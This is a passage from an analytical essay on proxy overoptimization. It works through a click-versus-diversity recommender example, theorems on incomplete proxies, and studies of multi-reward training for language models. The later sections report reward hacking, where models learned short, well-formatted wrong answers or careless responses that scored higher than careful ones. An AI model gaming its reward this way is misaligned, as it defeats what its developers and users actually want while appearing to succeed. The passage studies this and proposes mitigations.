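A small overshoot loses little because the slope of true utility is zero at the turning point. Near that point, the loss grows roughly with the square of the overshoot, from 0.07 at ten places past it to 0.30 at twenty. Further out, the loss grows faster, from 1.49 at forty places to 4.14 at fifty, because diversity is running out. A designer therefore doesn't need to find the turning point exactly, but does need to avoid the far end of the path. This applies to smooth curves. At a sharp corner, such as where a feed runs out of empty places, the full rate of loss begins immediately.

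### The break-even point

The *break-even point* is the later state at which true utility has fallen back to its starting level. In the running example it is at x = 80, the mirror image of the start. For other weights, we can find it by plotting the square root of each attribute, which turns the frontier into a quarter circle. Every full feed is then at an angle between 0° (all diverse) and 90° (all clickable), and the tangent of that angle is √(x/y).

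For a true utility of a√x + b√y, the turning point is at the angle whose tangent is a/b. True utility falls equally on both sides, so the break-even point is as many degrees past the turning point as the start was before it. The running example starts at 26.6°, turns at 45° and breaks even at 63.4°.

Suppose now that readers value clickable articles twice as much, so that U = 2√x + √y:

| Clickable (x) | Diverse (y) | True utility |
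|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 17.9 |
| 36 | 64 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 22.1 |
| 98 | 2 | 21.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

True utility peaks at x = 80, or 63.4°. It would fall back to its starting level at 100.3°, but the feed has no diverse articles left at 90°. Pushing the proxy to that limit leads to overoptimization, since the last 20 swaps lower true utility by 2.4, but readers still end up 2.1 better off than at the start. When the feed starts with 20 clickable and 80 diverse articles, making every swap leaves readers better off whenever clickable articles have more than about 1.62 times the weight of diverse ones.

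The starting point matters as much as the weights. If these readers' feed had started with 50 articles of each kind, they would have broken even at x = 98 and ended with a loss of 1.2. They gain overall if their full feed starts with fewer than 36 clickable articles and lose if it starts with more, because true utility at 36 is 20, the same as at the end. In the running example, where the two weights are equal, every full feed with at least one article of each kind ends up worse than it began. A proxy is more likely to do net good when it rewards something valuable that was scarce at the start.

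### More room

A larger budget can also prevent a net loss. Suppose the running example's 20 clickable and 80 diverse articles sit in a feed with B places, where B is more than 100 and the remaining places are empty. The recommender eventually fills the whole feed with clickable articles, so true utility ends at √B, which exceeds the starting level of 13.42 once B is above 180. With 200 places, true utility first rises to 19.9 as the recommender fills the empty places, then falls to 14.1 as it replaces the diverse articles.

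The empty places, not the larger size of the feed, keep readers from ending up worse off. If a feed of 200 places started full, with 40 clickable and 160 diverse articles, every level of true utility in the running example would be multiplied by √2, so readers would still lose a quarter of their starting utility.

The budget needed to make the final feed better than the first rises steeply with curvature. With equal weights and the same starting articles, the budget must exceed about 106 places at ρ = 0.1, 180 at ρ = 0.5, and 42,000 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1, no budget is large enough once the diverse articles are gone, because logarithmic utility, ln x + ln y, falls without limit as y approaches zero, whatever x is. If one diverse article remained, a feed of 1,601 places would match the starting utility.

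The infinite loss is irreparable because no number of clickable articles can compensate these readers for having no diversity at all. This doesn't depend on the logarithm. Readers whose utility is xy rank feeds in the same order, and for them a feed with no diversity has zero utility however many clickable articles it has. The break-even point and the turning point also stay where they were, because an increasing transformation of utility moves neither.

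### Theorem 2 and the floor

In all these examples the outcome depends on a floor, the level below which the omitted attribute cannot go. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describes what happens as that floor gets lower. It uses two terms. A set of states is *compact* if it is bounded and includes its own boundary. Optimization is *u-costly* if true utility ends at or below the level u whenever the proxy converges to its highest attainable value. (If the proxy keeps returning close to that value without settling there, true utility has to keep returning to u or below.)

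**Theorem 2.** The set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every u if and only if the following holds: for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that depends on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold T such that optimization is u-costly whenever the lower bound b_k is below T.

Suppose that, for every level of true utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility lie within a bounded region. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

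The company that buys clicks at a rising price illustrates the proof. It values clicks at 0.6 and cash at 0.4, x clicks cost x²/100, and it starts with no clicks, 100 units of cash and a true utility of 40. Since clicks cannot be negative, the feasible states worth at least u = 40 form a closed, bounded region, so one of them has the most clicks, with 150 clicks and a debt of 125. Any feasible state with more than 150 clicks must be worth less than 40, because otherwise it would belong to the region. If the company can borrow a little more than 125, an optimizer that counts only clicks will buy a 151st, and true utility will drop below 40 and stay there.

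The general proof follows the same steps. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value among those whose true utility is at least u. Because cost increases with every attribute, giving up a little of the omitted attribute k allows a little more of a proxy attribute. The low floor guarantees that some of k is left to give up.

For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that one of these regions is not compact. Some attribute can then go to plus or minus infinity through feasible states with true utility at least u. If the attribute grows, they use it alone as the proxy, and if it shrinks, they build a proxy from all the others. Either way, a path that zigzags through these states raises the proxy as far as it will go, while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

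The table shows how far the company's result depends on how much it can borrow:

| Most the company can borrow | Final number of clicks | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 122 | 53.5 |
| 125 | 150 | 40 |
| 300 | 200 | 0 |
| 800 | 300 | −140 |

True utility peaks at 75 clicks in every row. But if the company can borrow less than 125, it still ends up better off than it started.

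Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the result more strongly in their introduction, writing that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off". After the theorem, they do list a low floor as one of the result's two key criteria. True utility increases with every attribute, so it can never fall below its value when all the attributes are at their floors, and the loss is therefore limited for any fixed set of floors. "Arbitrarily worse off" holds only in the sense that we can make the loss as large as we like by choosing a lower floor.

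### Two objections

Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The theorem is too weak to establish that optimizing the proxy does any harm in the world as it is. In his example with a curved constraint, compactness holds, yet an optimizer that starts from x = 2 and y = 2 ends with a small gain because y cannot fall below zero. The same happens to the company that can borrow only 50. Whether a proxy does net harm depends on where the lower bound actually is, and the theorem guarantees only that some lower bound would be low enough for net harm to occur.

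The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility that is bounded below. If utility never falls below some level m, then all feasible states are worth at least m. The set of these states is unbounded because the constraint function puts no limit on how low attributes can go, so the condition fails. Neth finds it implausible that proxy failure should occur only if there is no limit to how bad things can get. He adds that unbounded utilities cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

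To illustrate, Neth replaces the true utility x + y with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. It ranks all states in the same order as x + y. The best state is still at about x = y = 3.32, and maximizing x still leads to the same corner. Starting from x = y = 3, maximizing x lowers the sigmoid from 0.998 to 0.986. Compactness holds for x + y but fails for the sigmoid, although only the scale has changed. Neth proves that all *positive affine* transformations, which multiply utility by a positive number and add a constant, preserve compactness, but other increasing transformations can destroy it.

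This second objection is decisive against the theorem as a general account of proxy failure, but a small change to the theorem answers most of it. A theorem about arbitrarily large losses has to exclude any utility that is bounded below, because such a utility cannot become arbitrarily low. However, the first half of the proof deals with one level u at a time. If we only want to know whether optimization ends below the starting level, it is enough that the feasible states at least as good as the start form a compact set. The sigmoid satisfies this condition from any starting point, because it does not change which states are at least as good as the start. Every increasing transformation preserves this version of the condition. The floor still has to be low enough, so the change does not address the first objection.

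### Harm with bounded utility

Other models of serious harm use bounded utility. Cross and colleagues assume that the attainable levels of all attributes are bounded, and call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if optimizing it eventually keeps expected true utility at or below a level η, whatever the optimizer and the initial probabilities. They prove that some proxy can lead to the worst state on the frontier, even when it includes every attribute and differs from true utility only in how it weighs them. They measure catastrophe against the range of attainable values, not the starting point, so an outcome can be catastrophic at a high enough η and still be better than the start.

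Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare the outcome with a starting level. In their model, a designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1, and an agent that knows its environment maximizes a proxy for that reward. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward that a policy can achieve when it contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a proxy that contains no such information. They expect the primordial value to be far lower than V₀, because a highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

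Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold V†, which can be as high as V₀:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q. If V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A proxy with less information leads to a result below the threshold, so if the threshold is V₀, the designer would have done better to leave the agent untrained.

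The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one outcome from the value of another. This is a strong assumption, because real preferences are highly structured and much of what a designer conveys about one outcome also applies to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax it only by grouping outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent between cells.

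They also prove that weak optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and a parameter λ sets the weight of the proxy relative to this penalty. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they do, then however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero give an expected true reward above V₀. If that proxy contains too little information to meet the bound, increasing λ without limit eventually takes true reward below the threshold. True reward therefore rises and then falls below its starting level, with bounded utility and no diminishing returns to any attribute. The result shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so a particular proxy may not help at first.

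### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's own alternatives stay within the model of attributes and leave each attribute's minimum unchanged. Both build on Theorem 1, under which optimization drives every omitted attribute to its minimum.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then cannot end in a best state, so the ideal proxy loss is positive. For two attributes with smooth, strictly concave terms that trade one for one, Minimal Balance is equivalent to the earlier condition for an eventual fall, that the first diverse article is worth more than the last clickable one.

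To motivate Minimal Balance, Neth imagines the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed resource. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a good bargain would give something to at least one of the others. This analogy makes the condition plausible but doesn't show that it holds in a given case. For readers with the linear utility 0.6x + 0.4y, the best feed allocates nothing to diversity, so Minimal Balance fails.

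*Actual Balance* compares outcomes with the starting state instead of the best one. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy then ends in a net loss. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the start, so that attribute cannot be at its minimum there.

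Neth also proves which changes of scale preserve each condition:

| Condition | What follows from it | Transformations that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True utility ends below any chosen level, if the floor is low enough | Positive affine |
| Minimal Balance | The final state is not the best one | Any that keep the same states best |
| Actual Balance | The final state is worse than the start | Any strictly increasing |

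Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that we can rank states. Neither requires us to say how much better one state is than another, so people who doubt that value can be measured that precisely can still use both.

The examples separate the two conditions:

| True utility | At the start | Best feasible | At the end | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
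|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 13.4 | 14.1 | 10 | Holds | Holds |
| 2√x + √y | 17.9 | 22.4 | 20 | Holds | Fails |
| √x + √y, 200 places | 13.4 | 20 | 14.1 | Holds | Fails |
| 0.6x + 0.4y | 44 | 60 | 60 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.4x + 0.6y | 56 | 60 | 40 | Holds | Holds |

In the running example, the best feed without diversity is worth 10, less than the 13.4 at the start, so Actual Balance holds. When clickable articles count double, the best feed without diversity is worth 20, more than the 17.9 at the start, so Actual Balance fails. In the last row, Actual Balance holds but true utility falls from the first swap, so Actual Balance doesn't imply an initial rise.

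With one proxy attribute and one omitted attribute, Actual Balance nearly restates its own conclusion. The best feed without diversity is where the recommender ends up, so checking the condition means comparing the start with the end. Actual Balance explains less than strict concavity, which accounts for why each further swap is worse than the last. But people may be able to judge whether Actual Balance holds without knowing their whole utility function. Readers who cannot put a number on diversity may still be sure that no supply of clickable articles would make up for losing all of it. Neth finds such judgments plausible in many cases, arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This argument is less convincing for a new feed that nobody has adjusted yet.

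With several omitted attributes, Actual Balance is a stronger condition than necessary. For example, the feed whose true utility is √x + √y + √z, where z is local news, might start with one clickable article, one diverse article and 98 pieces of local news, giving a true utility of 11.9. A feed with no local news could reach 14.1 if it were split equally between clickable and diverse articles, and so could one with no diverse articles, split equally between clickable articles and local news. Actual Balance therefore fails for both omitted attributes. But the recommender removes both, so true utility ends at 10, lower than at the start. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the omitted attributes at their minimum is worse than the start.

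Both conditions concern where optimization ends, and Neth notes that we can't infer from them how soon it gets there. In the running example, readers are still better off after 59 of the 80 swaps than they were at the start, so anyone evaluating the recommender at that point would judge it a modest success.

### Paying for a better objective

The size of the loss also affects whether it is worth a designer's effort to find out what readers really want. Neth points out that maximizing true utility beats maximizing the proxy if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal proxy loss. That loss is 4.14 in the running example and 2.36 when clickable articles count double.

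The designer can also leave the feed alone, which changes the answer in the running example. Maximizing true utility there yields 14.14 − c, where c is the utility lost in learning what the true utility is. Maximizing the proxy yields 10, and doing nothing yields 13.42. Doing nothing is therefore best if c exceeds 0.73, although maximizing true utility still beats maximizing the proxy until c reaches 4.14. When clickable articles count double, doing nothing yields 17.9 and maximizing the proxy yields 20. The designer should then learn the true utility if c is at most 2.36 and otherwise maximize clicks, even though the last 20 swaps will do harm.

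## Is it enough to give a neglected attribute a little weight?

A designer who studies what readers want will usually get only estimates. Suppose the news app's new proxy counts diversity, but at less than its true value. Diverse articles then add to the proxy score, and how many the recommender keeps depends on the estimated weights and the shape of the proxy.

### A shopper with the wrong weights

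The simplest case is a proxy that has the right shape and only the wrong weights. Jobst Heitzig and Simon Dima work through one in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024), a series of posts about AI agents that aim for a satisfactory result instead of the highest possible one. In their model, an agent shops for a household with a fixed budget. The household's true utility is a weighted sum of logarithms, one for each good. If the weights p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the fractions of the budget spent on each good, then

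U = p₁ ln f₁ + p₂ ln f₂ + …

plus a constant that depends on the prices and the size of the budget. A little more money for good j adds utility at the rate p_j/f_j. By the equal-marginal rule, the best division makes this ratio the same for every good, so each good's share of the budget equals its weight.

An agent with estimated weights q_j maximizes the same formula with q in place of p, so it spends the fraction q_j on good j. The household's loss is the best attainable utility minus the utility it gets:

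Σ p_j ln p_j − Σ p_j ln q_j = Σ p_j ln(p_j/q_j)

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and the estimated weights. It is the average, using the true weights, of the logarithm of the ratio of each good's true weight to its estimated weight. It is zero if the estimates are exact and positive otherwise.

In the news app, let true utility be ½ ln x + ½ ln y. The best feed still has 50 articles of each kind.

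| Diversity's weight in the proxy | Final feed (x, y) | Loss | Equally good feed, ideally divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50, 50 | 0 | 100 places |
| 0.4 | 60, 40 | 0.02 | 98 places |
| 0.25 | 75, 25 | 0.14 | 87 places |
| 0.1 | 90, 10 | 0.51 | 60 places |
| 0.01 | 99, 1 | 1.61 | 20 places |

The last column expresses the loss in places. Multiplying both attributes by the same number adds the logarithm of that number to utility, so a loss of 0.51 is as bad as shrinking an ideally divided feed from 100 places to 60.

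Halving diversity's weight lowers these readers' utility only slightly. The starting feed is already 0.22 below the best, so the recommender still leaves readers better off than at the start as long as diversity's weight is above 0.2. Below that, each further tenfold cut in the weight adds about 1.15 to the loss, without limit. With logarithmic utility, a weight of zero makes the loss infinite, so any positive weight is infinitely better than omission, but a weight of 0.01 still wastes four fifths of the feed.

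The effect is milder with the square roots of the running example. If the proxy is √x + w√y, the recommender stops where x/y = 1/w². Omitting diversity leaves readers' utility 4.14 below its maximum. Giving diversity a quarter of its true weight recovers about half of that loss, and giving it half recovers 82%, which brings readers back to their starting level. The worst possible loss is limited, but the recommender cuts diversity further than it would with logarithms. At w = 0.1, one diverse article remains, compared with nine under the logarithmic proxy.

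Heitzig and Dima assume the logarithm. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives the same loss from population growth. Many copies of an AI agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. Because growth multiplies across generations, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the fraction that reproduces. Growth is fastest when 80% of copies choose the task. If 95% choose it, average logarithmic growth is 0.14 lower per generation, which shrinks the population by about 13% per generation relative to the best mixture. If all of them choose it, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule.

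Utility in this model is linear in the weights, so a designer who is unsure whether an attribute matters does best on average by giving it its expected weight. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 90% chance that readers care only about clicks, and a 10% chance that they care equally about clicks and diversity. Diversity's expected weight is 0.05, so the recommender should keep five diverse articles. Readers then lose 0.05 in utility if they care only about clicks, and 0.83 if they care equally about both. Omitting diversity would have made the second loss infinite.

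### When every weight is a little wrong

A real proxy is likely to have errors in all of its weights. Heitzig and Dima simulated this by drawing random true weights for many households, then several sets of estimated weights for each household. They ranked 1,000 random ways of dividing the budget by estimated utility and averaged the true utility at each rank across all households and sets of estimates.

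A parameter σ set the size of the errors. At σ = 1, about two thirds of the estimates were within a factor of 2.7 of the true weight, and average true utility kept rising with estimated rank, from about −50 at rank 200 to about −37 at the top. At σ = 3, about two thirds were within a factor of 20, and average true utility rose until about rank 950 and then dropped sharply. In that case, an agent that always chose the division at the 95th percentile would have done better than one that always chose the top-ranked division.

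The drop probably occurs because large errors leave some valuable goods with almost no estimated weight. The highest-ranked divisions spend little on those goods, so they resemble the bottom row of the table above. The drop was larger when there were few goods and when their true weights were similar.

These curves are averages, so they show what a designer should expect before knowing which errors the proxy contains. Even at σ = 1, a single household can be worse off at the top rank than somewhat below it. The simulation also understates what an agent free to choose any division could do, since the best of 1,000 random divisions is usually less extreme than the division that maximizes estimated utility. Heitzig and Dima estimate that the maximizing division loses an average of about σ²/2 per unit of total weight when there are many goods and the errors are small. At σ = 0.5, this loss is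 0.125, equivalent to losing 12% of the budget.

### Adding everything up

A designer could also list every attribute, give each a reasonable weight, and add them up. The trouble is that the recommender may then treat a small difference in weight as decisive. From the earlier formula for the turning point, a proxy with curvature ρ leads to a feed with x/y = (a/b)^(1/ρ), where a and b are now the proxy's weights:

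| Curvature of the proxy (ρ) | Feed with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Feed with weights 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithms) | 75, 25 | 51, 49 |
| 0.5 (square roots) | 90, 10 | 52, 48 |
| 0.1 | 100, 0 (nearly) | 60, 40 |
| 0.01 | 100, 0 (nearly) | 98, 2 |
| 0 (linear) | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

With the proxy 0.51x + 0.49y, the recommender passes the turning point at 50 and continues until no diverse articles are left. If readers' true utility is √x + √y, it ends at 10, the same as if the proxy had ignored diversity. Reversing the weights produces a feed with no clickable articles, which is just as bad. With equal weights, every full feed has the same score, so the proxy doesn't keep the recommender at the best one.

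Measuring readers' tastes more accurately doesn't help. The proxy 2x + y already matches their preferences exactly at the starting feed, where a clickable article is worth two diverse ones. The proxy correctly rises with the first swap, but it also rises with the last fifty, which lower readers' true utility.

The result also depends on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier bulges outward, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute recommender, nearly equal weights lead to nearly equal amounts, and a linear proxy can work well. If it is straight or bends inward, a linear proxy pushes the amounts to extremes. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for designing molecules with a language model, describes the trade-offs between properties such as binding strength and drug-likeness as usually straight or inward-bending. It therefore replaces the average of the scores with their geometric mean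 or a smoothed minimum.

Developers often train language models on a weighted sum of several rewards, and a model can get worse at earning the hardest one even when it has as much weight as the others. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The models were learning to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

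In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyze a similar case with two rewards, one for correctness and one for brevity, each either 0 or 1. Suppose a model can answer carelessly or carefully. Careless answers are always short and are correct 10% of the time. Careful answers are correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. The total reward averages 1.10 for careless answers and 1.01 for careful ones. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of a common training method ends with only careless answers, even if careful ones were far more common at the start.

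Average reward is linear in how often the model gives each kind of answer, so even a small advantage for one kind is enough to make giving only that kind optimal, as it was for the recommender. Giving brevity less weight can reverse the result, but how much less depends on how well the model can solve the problems. In this example, careless answers earn more reward on average if brevity has more than 0.9 times the weight of correctness. If the problems were harder, so that careful answers were correct only 37% of the time, careless answers would earn more at any weight above 0.3 times that of correctness. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in real training that a weight that was safe for a model of one size failed for another.

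Their remedy is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when the two rewards were added. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies a similar idea to longer lists of criteria by grouping them and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each criterion is then worth more when the others are likely to hold, which makes them complements, as in U = xy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, calls the plain sum of correctness and four signs of good behavior "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one".

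A designer may not know the effective weights in a proxy. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rewards that average an AI judge's scores on several criteria. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by the margin by which the judge separates good answers from bad ones, so a criterion with a wide margin has more influence than one with a narrow margin, even if their assigned weights are equal. For one judge, the margins averaged 22 points with a standard deviation of about 9. Rescaling the scores to equalize the margins lowered the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 70%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria with narrow margins. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute worked better.

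### Diminishing returns in training objectives

Armstrong advised designers to build diminishing returns into objectives, and several groups have tried this with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The difference between two responses' rewards determines the probability that a person would prefer one to the other, but the rewards have no upper limit.

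Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the reward r with

u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a reasonably good reference response and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. So u is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. It is strictly concave, nearly a straight line for poor responses and nearly flat for very good ones. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the raw reward and a penalty of standard strength, training makes the second response about ten times as likely relative to the first. With the transformed reward, it makes it only 1.01 times as likely.

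The transformation also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the sum of the transformed rewards is higher for the balanced response. If the two judgments are independent, this second sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in both respects, and that probability is about 1.8 times as high for the balanced response.

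Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. A larger evaluator, not used in training, checked whether each response beat the original model's median on both attributes. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the original model, and its advantage was greatest at large distances, where training on the raw sum had begun to make responses worse. The improvement depended on the choice of reference, since applying the same curve with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than using no curve.

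One test suggests that the exact shape of the curve above the "good enough" level matters little. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a transformed harmlessness reward. The transformation doubled the slope below a threshold and used a logarithm above it. An AI judge rated the resulting model more harmless than one trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%, excluding ties. When they replaced the logarithm with a straight line, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. But this version was still concave, because the slope halved at the threshold, so the result is not evidence that a linear objective would do as well.

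Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several methods on Gemma2-2B with a single reward model. They trained each version on about 33,000 examples, then had an AI judge compare its responses with those of the model they had started from:

| Reward used in training | Share of comparisons won, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' transformation | 47.6% |
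| Linear rescaling to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| S-shaped function of r − r_ref | 70.8% |

The best method makes the reward level off at high values, but linear rescaling did almost as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the reward small relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, rather than from the levelling off. In later tests on four models, the S-shaped reward prevented a collapse in three, while the fourth didn't collapse even with the raw reward. Fu and colleagues report that their method does little to raise the best performance reached during training and mostly makes it last longer.

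A designer can lower an attribute's weight as its score improves, instead of choosing a curve in advance. In the running example, a linear proxy whose weights always matched readers' current marginal utilities would stop favoring clicks at 50 articles of each kind. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for responses that an AI judge scores on many criteria. It multiplies each criterion's weight by about (1 − P)², where P is the fraction of the maximum score that the model's better responses already achieve on that criterion, and then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. Apart from the rescaling, the new weight is the slope of a concave function of P.

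They trained three models and tested each on six benchmarks. The changing weights beat the best fixed method in all 18 comparisons, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. On criteria that were hard for the original models, the share of satisfactory responses rose by 5 to 10 points compared with fixed weights, while on easy criteria it changed by less than one point. When they calculated the new weights once and then froze them, one model averaged 46.0 on four of the benchmarks, about the same as with equal weights and below the 48.6 it reached with changing weights. This is fairly direct evidence that the benefit comes from lowering weights as scores rise. Rewarding only the lowest-scoring criterion, an extreme form of diminishing returns, did worse than equal weights for all three models, so more curvature is not always better.

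Yuan and colleagues also adjust the weights during training, raising them for rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. For one of their models, average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adjusted weights. The fixed weights still produced the higher average over accuracy, format and length, 75.4 against 66.8, so the model that had become worse at math was better by the linear proxy's standard.

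When rewards are only 0 or 1, applying a concave function to each response's rewards before adding them does no more than reweight them, because any increasing function of such a reward still takes just two values. Multiplying the rewards instead, as *GTAlign* (2025) does with scores for the benefit to the user and to the model, gives zero to a response that fails on either. But in Li and colleagues' example, careless and careful answers would then earn the same average reward, because each kind is both short and correct 10% of the time.

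Another problem arises when the diminishing returns apply to a total. A fixed reward per article cannot represent the value of another clickable article, because that value depends on how many the feed already has. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves more generally that rewards depending only on the current step cannot express any of the standard concave utilities of total reward. To account for this, the recommender would have to keep count of what it had already chosen.

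### What a curved proxy cannot protect

Theorem 1 applies to nonlinear proxies as well as linear ones. If the news app optimizes √x instead of x, the feed still ends up with 100 clickable articles.

In the earlier example with local news as a third attribute, suppose the designers include diversity with the right weight and the right curve but never think of local news, so the proxy is √x + √y. The recommender moves from 10 clickable articles, 60 diverse ones and 30 pieces of local news to 50, 50 and 0, and true utility falls from 16.39 to 14.14. This is much better than the 10 from a recommender that counted only clicks, but worse than leaving the feed alone. The curve balances clicks against diversity, but the proxy gives local news no value, so the recommender removes all of it.

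A proxy with diminishing returns can indirectly protect the attributes it omits if the optimizer is penalized for moving away from the starting state. The optimizer stops once further gains on the proxy are smaller than the added penalty, so whatever it has not yet used up remains. This protection depends on the strength of the penalty, not on how much the omitted attribute matters to anyone.

*AETDICE* (2026), a method for training agents on curved combinations of objectives, includes an example in which a simulated robot's first objective was a Cobb–Douglas utility, a product of powers of the attributes it counts, which rewards balance among them. This utility did not include safety, and the robot fell over in 21.3% of runs. Adding a term that penalized unsafe runs more steeply the further they fell short of a threshold reduced falls to 1.7% of runs.

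## Do real values and real trade-offs have the assumed shape?

The running example assumes square roots for what readers value and a full feed for what a recommender must give up to gain a click. If real values or trade-offs have a different shape, the mathematics still holds, but it applies to fewer cases.

### Does each further unit matter less?

Armstrong's intuition that twice as much friendship doesn't make up for a world without fun is good evidence against linear utility. It is weaker evidence for diminishing marginal utility, because it concerns a world with no fun at all. People whose utility is the product xy of friendship and fun would share the intuition, and so would people who need some minimum of fun and don't care about more.

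Most of the measurements concern money. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six large surveys, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, that asked people how happy or satisfied they were. They fitted the answers to the same power function that gave the turning point for different curvatures, replacing articles with income and controlling for work, age, education and marital status. Their combined estimate of the curvature ρ is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37), and the six individual estimates lie between 1.19 and 1.34. At ρ = 1.26, an extra dollar is worth about 18 times as much to someone with an income of $10,000 as to someone with $100,000.

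A value of ρ = 1.26 means much more curvature than the square roots in the running example. If a feed has 99 clickable articles and one diverse one, square roots make a little more diverse content worth about 10 times as much to the reader as a little more clickable content. With ρ = 1.26, it would be worth about 330 times as much.

But income is not an attribute of this kind. As Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, notes, the utility of income is the most that a person can achieve by dividing it in the best way among goods and services. Someone whose income falls can cut whatever matters least, while a click-counting recommender keeps cutting diversity. In the news app, the counterpart of income is the number of places in the feed, and two of the earlier utilities show how little its marginal utility reveals about the effect of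 pushing clicks:

| Readers' utility | Best feed with 100 places | With 200 places | With 300 places | Effect of pushing clicks in a full feed of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(1.2x + y) | 10.95 | 15.49 | 18.97 | Rises all the way |
| xy | 2,500 | 10,000 | 22,500 | Rises, then falls |

In the first row, each additional hundred places adds less than the previous hundred, but clicks never displace anything readers would prefer. In the second row, each additional hundred adds more than the previous one, and overoptimization still occurs.

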